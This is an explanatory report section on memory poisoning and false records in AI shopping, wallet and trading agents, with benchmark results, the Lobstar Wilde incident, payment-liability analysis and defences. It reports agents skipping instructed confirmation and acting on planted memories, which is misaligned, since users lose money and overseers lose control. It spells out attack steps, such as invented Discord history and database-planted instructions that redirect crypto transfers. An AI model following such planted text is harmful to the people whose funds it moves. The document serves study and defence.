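The best evidence here of real attempts is a February post by Microsoft (2026) about a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Some company websites have a button for summarising the page with the visitor's AI assistant. Microsoft found that some of these buttons contain hidden instructions that try to make the assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it ahead of others. It identified more than 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries.

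These attempts look more like aggressive marketing than theft. Notes to the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describe the aim as influencing what an assistant remembers and recommends over time, rather than exploiting it immediately. The visitor clicks a button to save reading time, and the company hopes to gain an advantage when the visitor later asks the assistant what to buy.

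A planted entry can be false about its source even when its content is true. A company that asks an assistant to treat it as trustworthy may be trustworthy, but if the assistant records this as the user's own preference, it credits the user with a preference they never expressed. The assistant may then give the entry more weight than it would give an advertisement.

Microsoft's count of prompts shows that companies tried to influence assistants' memories, but not how many people clicked the buttons, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many later recommendations changed. We can't estimate these numbers from the laboratory success rates, because those attacks used different text against different agents.

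For the planted entry to cause financial harm, the user would still have to ask about a relevant product, receive a different recommendation because of the entry, and then buy something worse or more expensive. Suppose a small business pays €1,150 for accounting software when an equally good product costs €1,000. The business loses €150, and the seller of the cheaper product loses a sale. If the recommended product was the better choice anyway, the business loses nothing, even though the manipulation worked.

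Showing such a loss would require records of the planted entry, the recommendation and the purchase, and some evidence of what the assistant would have recommended without that entry. A buyer who is content with the software has little reason to look for any of this.

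## False transaction records in wallet and trading agents

A false transaction record misleads an agent about its past transfers, its completed sales or the number of shares it owns, whereas a planted payment rule affects what it does next. Agents that control crypto wallets or trading accounts depend on such records for almost every decision. In 2025, two research groups tampered with these records, one using crypto transfers and the other simulated stock trading. In February 2026, a real wallet agent gave away all its tokens after apparently losing track of what it held.

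### One user's message and another user's transfer

ElizaOS is an open-source framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and chat on social media. Each agent can control a crypto wallet, which holds the secret keys that authorise transfers on a blockchain, a public ledger. Nobody can normally cancel a completed transfer. Bots built with ElizaOS managed more than $25 million in total, according to *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025). The framework hides the keys from the language model and leaves transfers to separate software, so the model can't leak a key. However, the model still decides when to request a transfer and which address to use.

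The researchers first connected an agent to an account on X and replied to one of its posts, asking it to send 0.001 ether to "my other account". The agent did so, first on a test network with worthless coins and then with real money. Marking posts from X as untrusted data, and telling the model not to follow instructions in them, stopped this attack. But the defence failed if the wallet's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. The agent's history then accurately showed a successful transfer, which made the stranger's request look normal even though it gave the stranger no authority over the wallet.

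ElizaOS also keeps the conversations of all its users, on every platform, in one shared memory. Patlan and colleagues used this to redirect a transfer in four steps:

1. On Discord, a chat platform, an attacker sends the agent a message containing invented past exchanges in ElizaOS's own format. They include the attacker's wallet address, and the message ends with a question about flowers.
2. The agent answers the question about flowers and saves the whole message.
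3. On X, a different user asks the agent to send some ether.
4. The software retrieves the invented exchanges along with the real history, and the agent sends the ether to the attacker.

The second user made a correct request and may never have used Discord. Marking posts from X as untrusted doesn't stop this attack, because the false text comes from the agent's own memory. The researchers ran it on the test network, so nobody lost money.

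They also tried writing to the memory database directly. They added an instruction to the history of an agent for the Cosmos group of blockchains to replace the recipient's address in all future transfers, and the agent then sent a user's test tokens to the attacker. This attack requires access to the database, which is harder to get than a Discord account, although many ElizaOS bots keep their memory in online storage. The Cosmos entry was a false instruction, much like the planted supplier rules, rather than a record of conversations that never took place, like the Discord message.

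### Four models and three sets of instructions

Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark called CrAIBench to measure the problem more broadly. Its main part has 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attack cases. The tasks cover basic blockchain operations, trading, collective votes and digital collectibles. In one trading case, the agent's memory falsely records that a "user security policy" requires it to buy a token called PHISH instead of ether. A smaller part has 31 single-step tasks and 121 attack cases.

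The researchers put each false memory directly into the model's input, labelled as a summary of past actions. The results therefore show what a model does after retrieving a false memory, but not how often an attacker could get one stored and retrieved.

The tests covered four models with three sets of instructions. The standard set had no specific warning about false memories. The second warned the model about risky content in its memory, and the third told it to get the user's explicit confirmation before any transaction. All three marked retrieved text as data. The table combines the published results for the three areas, weighted by the number of attack cases. The last two columns show how many of the 135 ordinary tasks each model completed without an attack.

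| Model | Attack success: standard | Attack success: warning | Attack success: confirmation | Tasks done: standard | Tasks done: confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 93% | 92% | 62% | 122 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 77% | 48% | 122 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 78% | 64% | 46% | 102 | 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 75% | 51% | 40% | 126 | 101 |

For comparison, the researchers put the same harmful requests into the data that the agent read during its task. With the standard instructions, these requests had a 75% success rate against Claude Sonnet 3.5, almost as high as that of false memories. With the warning, the rate fell to 13%, compared with 64% for false memories. Claude Sonnet 3.7 resisted almost all requests in the data, even without the warning, but followed most of the false memories. The newer model and the warning protected the agent much more against harmful requests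 in the data than against false memories, which appeared to be the agent's own history.

Asking for confirmation looks like the best of the three defences, but some of the fall in successful attacks probably came from agents that did nothing. In the last two columns, GPT-4o completed 122 ordinary tasks with the standard instructions and only 25 when it had to ask first. The benchmark apparently had no user to reply, so an agent that stopped to ask would complete neither the task nor the attack.

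The confirmation rule was also only an instruction, so the model could ignore it. In the tasks on votes and collectibles, Claude Sonnet 3.7 followed false memories in 60% of cases with the confirmation rule and 31% with the warning. One of these false memories describes a vote as "Pre-approved, confirmation not required", which may help explain the result. If payment software had held every transfer until the user replied, the model could not have skipped confirmation.

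Even a real reply from the user might not have prevented the theft. *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, an article by d'Oleire Uquillas from Princeton's AI Lab, reports that agents asked for permission but still offered the attacker's address as the default. A user who checked the amount but overlooked the address would have approved the transfer.

Extra training worked much better, at least on the easy tasks. Patlan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories added and 3,000 ordinary requests. Attacks succeeded in 103 of the 121 single-step cases (85.1%) before the training and in two (1.7%) after it. The model also became slightly better at ordinary tasks. But the researchers report no results for this model on the longer tasks, which require keeping track of the user's request across several tool calls. The model may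 also have learned to recognise the style of the false memories in its training data, so false memories written in a new style could still work.

All four models in the table are now old, but GPT-5.6-Luna still acted on planted memories in 2026 tests by Yang and colleagues. The percentages in those tests are lower, but they don't measure how much models have improved, because they also count tasks in which the agent never retrieved the planted text.

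### Invented trades in a stock account

A false record can do damage without redirecting a transfer to a particular address, if it misleads the agent about its holdings. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replaying US stock prices from 1 to 31 October. Each agent started with $5,000 and could trade about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 index.

The researchers tested an adaptive agent, in which the language model decides which tools to use and when, and a procedural agent, which always follows the same sequence of analysis, decision and order. In the first experiment, they tampered with the position files that the agents read at the start of a session to learn their holdings. At intervals, the researchers added invented trades showing that the agent had sold its holdings and bought other stocks. These entries had real prices and plausible timestamps, so they looked like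 the genuine ones.

In the second experiment, the researchers changed the holdings the software reported when the agent checked its account, but left the true record of trades intact. Their description of the method also includes false cash balances, order results and profits, but they altered only the holdings in this experiment.

In the table, exposure is the average value of the agent's positions as a share of the account's value. Drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low.

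| Agent and condition | Return | Exposure | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, no attack | 7.81% | 74.58% | 2.33% |
| Adaptive, invented trades | 1.88% | 59.24% | 3.41% |
| Adaptive, false holdings | 9.83% | 87.62% | 3.12% |
| Procedural, no attack (first experiment) | 0.99% | 24.03% | 1.53% |
| Procedural, invented trades | −0.17% | 30.99% | 1.74% |
| Procedural, no attack (second experiment) | 0.91% | 20.78% | 1.59% |
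| Procedural, false holdings | −61.02% | 646.86% | 91.97% |

The invented trades cut the adaptive agent's profit for the month from about $391 to $94, a gain of 1.88%, and turned the procedural agent's $50 profit into a loss of about $9. According to Yan and colleagues, the losses built up gradually. An owner who saw only the monthly return would probably blame the strategy or the market rather than suspect that somebody had edited the account's history.

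### How a false sale doubles a position

An invented example shows why the false holdings had such different effects. An agent plans to hold 100 shares of a company and already does. The shares cost $50 each, and the account also has $15,000 in cash. Someone then adds a false record that the agent has sold all 100 shares.

| | Agent's record | Actual account |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 shares, $15,000 cash | 100 shares, $15,000 cash |
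| After the false sale | 0 shares, $20,000 cash | 100 shares, $15,000 cash |
| After the agent buys again | 100 shares, $15,000 cash | 200 shares, $10,000 cash |

After the second purchase, the agent's record matches its plan, so it has no reason to look for a mistake. Checking the account's total value wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both columns add up to $20,000. The totals differ only when the price moves. If the shares fall to $45, the record shows a loss of $500, but the account has lost $1,000.

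Call the planned holding *T*, the recorded holding *B* and the actual holding *H*. The agent orders the difference between its plan and its record:

order = T − B

new holding = H + T − B

In the example, the new holding is 100 + 100 − 0 = 200. The agent then records its purchase and stops buying, so a single false sale leaves it with 100 shares too many. The error grows if the agent gets the same false reading every time it checks. After *n* decisions, its holding is:

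H + n(T − B)

If the software always reports zero shares, the agent buys another 100 at each decision. If it always reports 150, the agent sells 50 each time. Once its real shares run out, the agent may start selling short, which means selling borrowed shares that it must buy back later, at a loss if the price has risen.

Similarly, the adaptive agent in TradeTrap always saw a holding of zero in the target stock, so it kept buying. A single stock peaked at 63% of the portfolio, compared with 39% without the attack. The stock rose that month, and the agent earned more than it would have with correct records. An owner who judged the agent by its profit might have taken the fault for an improvement. In a falling market, the same fault would have increased the agent's losses.

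The procedural agent saw a constant positive holding and kept selling in a rising market. Its positions averaged about six and a half times the value of its account, and the $5,000 shrank to $1,928.82. (A loss of 61.02% would leave slightly more, and Yan and colleagues don't explain the difference.) The drawdown was 92%, so if the account peaked near $5,000, it fell to about $400 before partly recovering.

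A real broker would probably have demanded more money or closed the positions long before that. The 61% loss therefore shows what the agent does when nothing limits its orders, and is a poor estimate of what a customer would lose. The simulation also left out trading fees and the effect of large orders on prices. It covers one month, with no reported range of results from repeated runs, so the adaptive agent's extra two percentage points could partly be luck.

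Yan and colleagues conclude that procedural agents cope better with false news but are highly vulnerable to false account records. Their evidence for a difference between the designs is weak, because the two agents received opposite false readings. An adaptive agent whose account always showed shares it didn't own might also have sold short. In the experiment with invented trades, the adaptive agent's return fell by 5.9 percentage points and the procedural agent's by only 1.2.

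An agent can also have a false record of its positions when nobody has touched its files. In another TradeTrap experiment, the researchers fed an adaptive agent false prices. It bought nine Apple shares at $100 and five Microsoft shares at $200, and the next day it reported selling all of them. On the third day, it reported still having the Apple shares and decided to do nothing. Yan and colleagues call this a hallucination.

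Another possible explanation is that the Apple sale never went through, and the false report was the one from the second day. On the third day, the agent reported $3,352.95 in cash. Selling both stocks should have left it with $5,667.75, but selling only the Microsoft shares would have left $3,341.70, which is very close to the reported figure. The published log doesn't contain enough information to determine which report was false. In a real account, the broker's record of completed trades would show which sales went through.

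### Lobstar Wilde gives away its tokens

Lobstar Wilde was a trading agent with its own crypto wallet and X account. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, its creator, OpenAI employee Nik Pash, gave it about $50,000 to turn into $1 million. The agent also held a large amount of LOBSTAR, a memecoin (a token whose price depends mostly on jokes and publicity) associated with it. On 22 February 2026, the agent sent its entire holding of 52.4 million LOBSTAR tokens to a stranger on X who had asked for 4 SOL (the Solana blockchain's currency) to treat his uncle's tetanus.

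The transfer is reasonably well sourced, since several outlets agree on the recipient, the token and the approximate amount. Its cause is less certain. HODL FM shows that Pash posted a retrospective on X the next day. Chloe (2026), a writer for the crypto news site ChainCatcher, relays his explanation that a tool error forced the agent's session to restart and that the new session did not rebuild the wallet's state. *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (The Bitcoin Street Journal, 2026) reports that the agent then mistook its total holdings for a recent purchase.

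Other accounts differ. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the transfer to a misreading of the stranger's request. Some people suspected a publicity stunt. Another theory is that the agent misplaced a decimal point. This fits the claim, reported in Sikder's *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (2026), that it sent 1,000 times as many tokens as it intended. A thousandth of the transfer was worth about $250 at the time, not far from the value of 4 SOL, which was about $350. But the agent posted that it had meant to send four dollars.

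Pash's explanation is probably the best of these because it accounts for the size of the transfer. An agent that mistook its whole balance for a small purchase could easily send all of it, whereas a misplaced decimal point would produce the agent's exact balance only by coincidence. However, Pash built the agent, and no independent investigator appears to have confirmed the explanation.

If he is right, the agent made a wrong assumption because its record of its earlier holdings was missing, not because anyone had planted a false record. Looking up the wallet's balance might not have helped, because the balance was correct but did not show where the tokens had come from.

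### What the tokens were worth

The tokens had a quoted value of roughly $250,000 when the agent sent them, though most headlines put the loss at about $441,000. The price rose after the story spread, according to the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua in *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar*. The site also reports that the recipient sold all the tokens within about 15 minutes for only around $40,000, or 16% of their quoted value at the time of the transfer.

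The quoted value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, and that price may apply only to a small sale. Many crypto exchanges trade from a pool of tokens and a pool of money, and set the price so that the product of the two pools stays constant. Each sale adds tokens and removes money, which lowers the price for the next one. Ignoring fees, someone who sells *S* tokens into a pool that already holds *L* receives:

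proceeds = quoted value × L / (L + S)

In a simplified model that ignores other buyers and sellers, a seller who receives 16% of the quoted value must be selling about five times as many tokens as the pool holds. A sale of 52.4 million tokens quoted at $250,000 would therefore bring in about $40,000 if the pool held about 10 million tokens.

The owner's loss therefore depends on what the agent could otherwise have done with the tokens. Selling them all at once would probably also have brought in about $40,000. Selling them slowly might have brought in more, but the price could have collapsed first. The $441,000 figure is the least useful of the three because it includes a price rise that the accident helped to cause.

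### Lost transfers and losing trades

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *SoK*, a survey of the security of agents that buy, sell and pay, that research on language-model security often overlooks features of finance such as irreversible payments. Another example with invented figures illustrates how irreversibility affects losses. Suppose one agent sends $5,000 to an attacker's wallet, and another buys $5,000 of shares by mistake.

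loss on the transfer = amount sent − amount recovered

loss on the trade = fall in the shares' value + cost of selling them

Once the blockchain confirms the transfer, the first agent has lost $5,000 unless the recipient chooses to return it. The second agent still holds shares it can sell. If their price typically moves by 2% a day and each day's move is independent of the last, the typical gain or loss grows with the square root of time, from $100 after one day to $200 after four and $500 after 25. Finding the error on the first day therefore greatly reduces the second owner's exposure but does nothing to recover the first owner's money.

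The unwanted shares are also about as likely to rise as to fall over a few days, so the mistake adds risk but doesn't guarantee a loss. The adaptive agent in TradeTrap made extra money this way, whereas a redirected transfer never helps the owner.

Periodic human review helps more with the doubled position than with the transfer to the attacker. Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy, from agents that only give advice to agents that manage money with no human oversight of individual transactions. At the level just below full autonomy, people review the agent's work periodically. Someone reviewing it weekly would find the doubled position in time to sell the extra shares, probably at a modest loss. They would also find the transfer, but by then they could do little except prevent another one.

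Some bad trades are expensive to close. A short position can lose more than the original sale brought in, because a price can rise without limit. Closing a large position in a thinly traded token can cost most of its quoted value, as it did for the man who received the LOBSTAR tokens.

An attacker would normally prefer to make an agent transfer money to them, since making it buy the same shares twice earns them nothing. But Patlan and colleagues describe how an attacker can profit from an agent's purchase. An attacker who already owns an obscure token uses fake accounts to praise it on social media, and a trading agent that follows social media sentiment buys it at an inflated price. The attacker then sells, and the price collapses. The agent can in principle still sell its tokens, but it may struggle to find a buyer.

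## Who pays when a shopping agent buys on a false price

A wallet agent that sends tokens to a stranger can rarely get them back. But a shopping agent usually pays a known seller through a bank or card network, so an unhappy customer can ask the seller, the bank or card issuer, or the agent's provider for her money back.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy photo-editing software for at most $200. The agent's memory lists a one-year subscription at $89, an introductory price that ended months ago, so the agent chooses it over a rival at $120. The seller's checkout shows the real price, $189, and the agent pays because that is within the limit. The customer later finds the charge on her statement and wants $100 back.

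### How much she has lost

The seller no longer offered the subscription at $89, so the customer's loss isn't necessarily the $100 difference. As in Moffatt's case against Air Canada, it depends on what would have happened with the correct information.

| If the agent had known the real price, she would have | Her loss |
|---|---|
| Bought the same subscription anyway | $0 |
| Bought nothing, although the subscription is worth $130 to her | $59 |
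| Bought the rival at $120, which suits her equally well | $69 |
| Bought the same subscription from another seller at $89 | $100 |

Since the agent chose by price, $69 is probably the best estimate. She may still ask for the full $100, or cancel and ask for all $189.

### Target's terms and returns

The US retailer Target updated its terms on 22 March 2026 to cover purchases by AI agents. Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026) treat orders from an agent that both the customer and Target have approved as "transactions authorized by you". The customer must review the agent's activity and promptly report anything outside its permissions. EMARKETER's *Target limits liability as AI shopping assistants gain traction* concludes that shoppers would have to pay even if the agent quoted the wrong price.

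Target's terms give the customer some grounds to dispute a purchase. One sentence covers actions within the permissions she approved, while another covers an authorised agent's purchases without mentioning those limits. If the agent had spent $250 against her $200 limit, she could have used the narrower sentence to dispute the charge. Target also agrees to consider the permissions in effect at the time, evidence of authorisation and applicable law. But the agent spent $189, which was within her limit.

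Returning the purchase looks more promising. Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that, according to a Target spokesperson, products bought through Google's Gemini assistant remain eligible for return or exchange under the standard policy. The customer wouldn't have to prove that the agent made a mistake. If the product qualified, she would give it up and get back the whole $189, which seems more likely for an unopened coat than for a subscription she has already activated.

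She should correct the agent's memory before asking it to return anything. Target's terms allow an approved agent to start returns and place orders, so an agent with the $89 price still in its memory could return the subscription and buy it again.

### Unauthorised payments and mistaken ones

US payment law protects consumers much better against unauthorised payments than against authorised payments made by mistake. Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account, defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit (quoted in Bits about Money, *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes*).

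The $189 purchase meets neither condition, because the customer gave the agent permission to spend up to $200 and received a year's subscription. If a thief used her bank login to buy himself a subscription, that payment would meet both. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, guidance from the US consumer finance regulator, also treats payments made with stolen login credentials as unauthorised.

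Her argument would be stronger if the agent had told her, "I found it for $89", and she had agreed to that purchase. She could then say she had authorised $89, whatever the general limit. This would help her most against the agent's provider, since the bank may still be entitled to rely on the access she gave the agent.

### Debit payments

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts. According to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services, a consumer is liable for up to $50 of unauthorised transfers if she reports the problem within two business days and up to $500 after that. If she doesn't report it within 60 days of her statement, her liability for later transfers is unlimited.

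Those limits don't apply to an authorised purchase. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, the law presumes that a transfer is authorised if the consumer gave an agent her credentials, even if the agent does something she did not intend. Chargeflow describes similar official guidance about lending a card to a relative, under which the consumer is liable for the relative's overspending until she tells the bank to stop accepting the card from that person. Telling the bank to block the shopping agent would therefore prevent another purchase but wouldn't recover the $189.

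Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning extends to AI. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that shopping agents could greatly increase banks' liability, while Goodwin considers the question of liability between customers and banks largely settled. Chargeflow notes that it is unsettled whether an AI agent counts as a person the consumer has given access to.

Whether the agent counts as a person or as software probably doesn't change the result here. If it counts as a person, it had permission to spend $189, and if it counts as software, the customer used it to make her own payment. The question matters more when an agent exceeds its limit.

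### Credit cards

Under the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, which apply to consumer credit cards, a payment can be authorised through actual, implied or apparent authority, so even an agent's $250 purchase might count as authorised. If the use was unauthorised, the cardholder is liable for at most $50.

If the customer paid by credit card, she can also dispute charges for goods or services that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The seller would reply that it offered a subscription for $189 and supplied it. If she cancelled at once without using the subscription, she could still argue that she never accepted it. That argument would be very weak if she had used it to edit photos for a month.

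Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) predicts that dissatisfied customers will seek returns or chargebacks, which reverse card payments. Goodwin warns that customers who merely regret a purchase may claim a failure of acceptance or delivery. If the card issuer upholds the dispute, the merchant usually bears the loss, even though it charged the correct price. Too many chargebacks can also lead to penalties or the loss of the merchant's payment processor.

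### Business payments

If a design studio's agent instead pays the $189 by wire transfer, the payment is governed by Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which all US states have adopted in nearly identical form. Goodwin explains that a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even when nobody authorised it. The studio therefore has no good claim against its bank for a payment it did authorise, even though the price was old.

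A business loses much more under this rule when the false entry is a supplier's bank account and the agent pays a whole invoice to a fraudster. The business would generally have to try to recover the money from the fraudster or the agent's provider, and it might still owe the supplier.

Customers have even fewer options if the agent pays in stablecoins (crypto tokens designed to hold a steady value). The x402 protocol, which lets an agent pay a website in stablecoins, has no chargeback mechanism, according to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*. The seller could still choose to refund the $189, but the customer couldn't ask a card issuer to reverse the payment.

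### Evidence of the customer's instruction

Visa introduced its framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*. Chargeflow describes the edition of 24 October, which requires the agent's provider to:

- obtain the cardholder's consent and verify her identity before storing her card credentials or acting on instructions
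- give payment instructions an expiry date
- use only criteria that the cardholder has defined
- keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days

The same edition makes the cardholder responsible for the provider's actions, but doesn't create a separate procedure for disputes about agents.

Whether the agent followed the customer's instruction depends on the exact wording. If she asked for "photo-editing software up to $200", the purchase matches her request, but if she asked for the cheapest suitable program, the agent broke her instruction by passing over the rival at $120, even though it stayed within the limit. A saved copy of her request would help settle which she asked for, and a record of the rival's price would help prove the mistake.

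Mastercard's general standards for agent payments call for clear user intent, secure credentials and an agent that others can verify. FBT Gibbons found that Mastercard's public transaction rules did not yet mention agents, and that its requirements for them appeared in separate programmes such as Agent Pay. In March 2026 Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent, a specification it developed with Google for a tamper-resistant record that links the customer's identity and request to the agent's action. The announcement doesn't require its use for every Mastercard purchase.

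Google's payment protocol uses two signed records, an Intent Mandate for what the customer wants and a Cart Mandate for the purchase itself. If an agent relies on a false price in memory and buys a $189 subscription, the customer's signature on an Intent Mandate for "up to $200" doesn't show that she knew the price. But if she also approved a cart containing the $189 subscription, it would be hard to blame the false memory for the purchase.

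### Why the log needs the $89 price

A record of the customer's instruction would show a $200 limit, and the order confirmation would show a $189 payment. Neither contains the false price, so the purchase looks normal. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* notes that the public dispute guides have no specific category for evidence of how an agent interpreted its instructions, and no field for the instruction's contents.

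The provider's log should therefore record the stored price at the time of purchase, its source and date, and the checkout price. A link to the memory entry isn't enough, because someone may correct the entry before the dispute. The log should also show whether the agent compared the two prices. If the log doesn't show that the agent retrieved the $89 entry, the provider could argue that the agent chose the subscription for its features.

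120 days may be too short a time to keep these details. That period normally covers a credit card dispute, but a contract claim against the provider could come later, and a customer might not notice the price until an annual subscription renews.

The source of the $89 also affects who should pay. The table gives a plausible allocation, not an established legal rule.

| Source of the $89 price | Strongest claim |
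|---|---|
| The customer entered it by mistake | Probably none |
| The seller advertised $89 but charged $189 | Against the seller |
| The agent saved an old offer without its end date | Against the agent's provider |
| The model made it up | Against the agent's provider |
| Someone planted it in a web page | Against that person, and perhaps the provider |

### Rule changes in late 2026

Chargeflow found no US, EU or UK law in force by mid-November that was written specifically for purchases by AI agents. It also found no guidance from the US consumer finance regulator on how Regulation E or Regulation Z applies to these purchases. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that it was not the time for new laws on AI agents. He also warned companies not to use agents to escape blame.

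The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. It would let consumers choose whether an agent must ask for confirmation before every purchase, only before purchases that meet criteria they set, or never. A customer who asked to confirm anything over $100 would see the $189 price before the agent could buy. She would keep her consumer rights even if she chose no confirmation. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

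In a consultation on payment rules, the UK Treasury asked whether the rules on consent and liability needed to change for AI agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, and the Treasury had not published a response by 16 November.

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched for some US subscribers on 13 November, requires biometric approval of each payment. If an agent's memory listed an item at $89 but the customer approved a screen showing $189, she would have much less reason to blame the false entry. OpenAI also plans to allow pre-approved purchases, which would again let an agent buy before the customer sees the actual price.

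### The case for making the customer pay

The customer chose to delegate the purchase, set the $200 limit and received the product. She could also have asked to see the price first. According to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, Visa's service lets users require approval prompts as well as set spending limits. If someone else always covered her losses, she would have little reason to choose a sensible limit.

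The photo customer agreed to spend up to $200, but that doesn't mean she would accept any purchase below that price. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight within every stated preference but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller could argue that a usable connection was an unstated condition. The photo customer could similarly argue that she expected the agent to check prices before comparing products. She also has no practical way to correct a stored price she can't see.

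### The case for making the merchant pay

A customer can recover money from the merchant relatively easily through a chargeback. Goodwin recommends that the merchant, which controls the checkout and return terms, show the user clear terms before the agent completes the purchase. A merchant that makes cancellation easy could settle a $189 complaint for less than it would cost to dispute it.

This seller displayed the correct price, delivered what it sold, and couldn't know that an agent had a price of $89 stored in memory. If the seller had to pay, it would become an insurer for other companies' memory systems. Large merchants may be able to pass the cost to an agent's provider by contract, but Goodwin notes that small merchants are less likely to have the bargaining power to do this.

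### The case for making the agent's provider pay

The provider designed the memory and could have made the agent compare the stored price with the checkout price. It also holds the records that could explain the mistake. If one purchase in 1,000 led to a valid $100 claim (a hypothetical rate), refunds would cost the provider an average of ten cents per purchase. That seems a reasonable price for letting customers rely on the agent.

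A provider could reply that it never guaranteed the best price and that the customer may have supplied the $89 herself. If it had to refund every disappointing purchase, it would probably ask customers to confirm each one, so the agent would save them less effort. Its contract may also limit what customers can recover. In Goodwin's view, disputes between users and providers are unsettled, and the outcome depends on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

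The provider still seems the best party to bear losses from prices that its own system made up or copied without an end date. One such entry in shared memory could mislead 5,000 customers, and the provider can correct it for all of them at once. Each customer has at most $100 at stake in this example, so few would sue. Unless the provider offers refunds or the seller accepts a return, the customer will probably bear the loss.

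## Checks on stored facts and on payments

The customer whose agent relied on an old $89 price has to argue about a refund after the payment. The software could have prevented this dispute by comparing that price with the checkout price before paying. A business can check a fact when someone saves it, when an agent uses it and just before a payment, and can look for errors afterwards.

OWASP's playbook on memory poisoning recommends about twenty measures, from recording the source of each entry to restoring an earlier copy of the memory. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* focuses on false statements that a model made up. The AI governance framework of FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, refers to OWASP's list of agentic risks, which names dangers rather than controls. OWASP and AWS give no test results for their recommendations. Several research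 groups tested defences in 2026 and found that some performed badly.

### Who may save a rule or a price

In the refund example, a customer's claim in a chat could become a rule for every agent. The retailer can prevent this by restricting who may write each kind of entry. The pricing team writes prices, the refunds manager writes refund rules, and support agents write only notes about individual customers. A support agent could then record only the note "customer says a colleague promised a refund on opened items", which no agent may treat as policy.

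*MemSentry* (2026) proposes a strict version of this. Its software quarantines every entry from an unverified external source, whatever the entry says, so a persuasive email stays out. It accepts an entry only if it comes from a trusted internal source with authority over that part of the memory, looks low-risk, and belongs to an ordinary category, such as a preference or a schedule. But a supplier's genuine price rise would also be quarantined, and an employee would have to release it.

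OWASP recommends recording the source of every memory update. Its playbook on tools also recommends peer review and version control for memory definitions, as programmers use for code. At the retailer, an employee would approve each new refund rule before any agent could read it. The retailer handles 4,000 refund requests a day but changes its refund rules only a few times a year, so this approval takes very little work. The business may have to switch it on. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, logs every write but doesn't require approval by default.

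An expiry date would have prevented the wrong blender refund. When the manager's strike rule enters the memory, the software should store "31 March" in a separate field and stop returning the entry on 1 April. OWASP also recommends limiting how long agents keep memories, based on how sensitive the data is, but prices and policies need limits based on how quickly they change. The entry for a promotion should expire when the promotion ends, and a refund rule might need renewal every quarter.

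Source labels and expiry dates help only if they survive later processing. When software merges two entries, it should keep the earlier expiry date, the narrower scope and the less trusted source. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels survive, using false policy documents in a memory shared by several agents. An existing defence, FIDES, tracked sources within a session but lost the label in 101 of 110 cases when a later session retrieved the document, and the attack succeeded in all 101. The researchers' version, which saves the label with the document, blocked 107 of the 110 attacks. They designed both the attack and the defence, so a test by another group would be more convincing.

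### Screening the text of new entries

Many memory products also check the content of new entries. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this approach on Aegis, his own company's memory product. He added 360 plain false statements, such as a wrong number of playlists on a user's Spotify account, to a set of long chat histories. The false statements made up only 1.2% of the entries, but the share of questions answered correctly fell from 85.0% to 30.0%.

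Aegis's screening rejected none of the 360 false statements. It works well against hidden instructions, catching 83.2% of them in a separate test while flagging only 1.5% of harmless text that contained suspicious words. But the false statements contained no instructions. A statement such as "Opened items get a full refund within 90 days" reads like any other refund rule, and software can recognise it as false only by comparing it with the approved policy.

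Dash and colleagues found similar limits in four defences designed for prompt injection. Without adaptation, none of them combined a high detection rate with few false alarms. All four detected attacks with obvious warning signs much more often than subtle ones.

OWASP has a free screening tool, Agent Memory Guard. In a benchmark the project ran itself, the tool caught 37 of 40 attacks and raised no false alarms on 15 harmless samples, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*. With so few harmless samples, the real false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. No independent test appears to have been published.

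Agent Memory Guard checks for injected instructions, leaked secrets, unusually large entries and changes to protected entries. A retailer could store its refund policy as a protected entry, and the tool would detect any change to it. The tool has no detector for a false rule saved as a new entry beside the real one. Project leader Vaishnavi Gudur calls the current detectors "a first layer".

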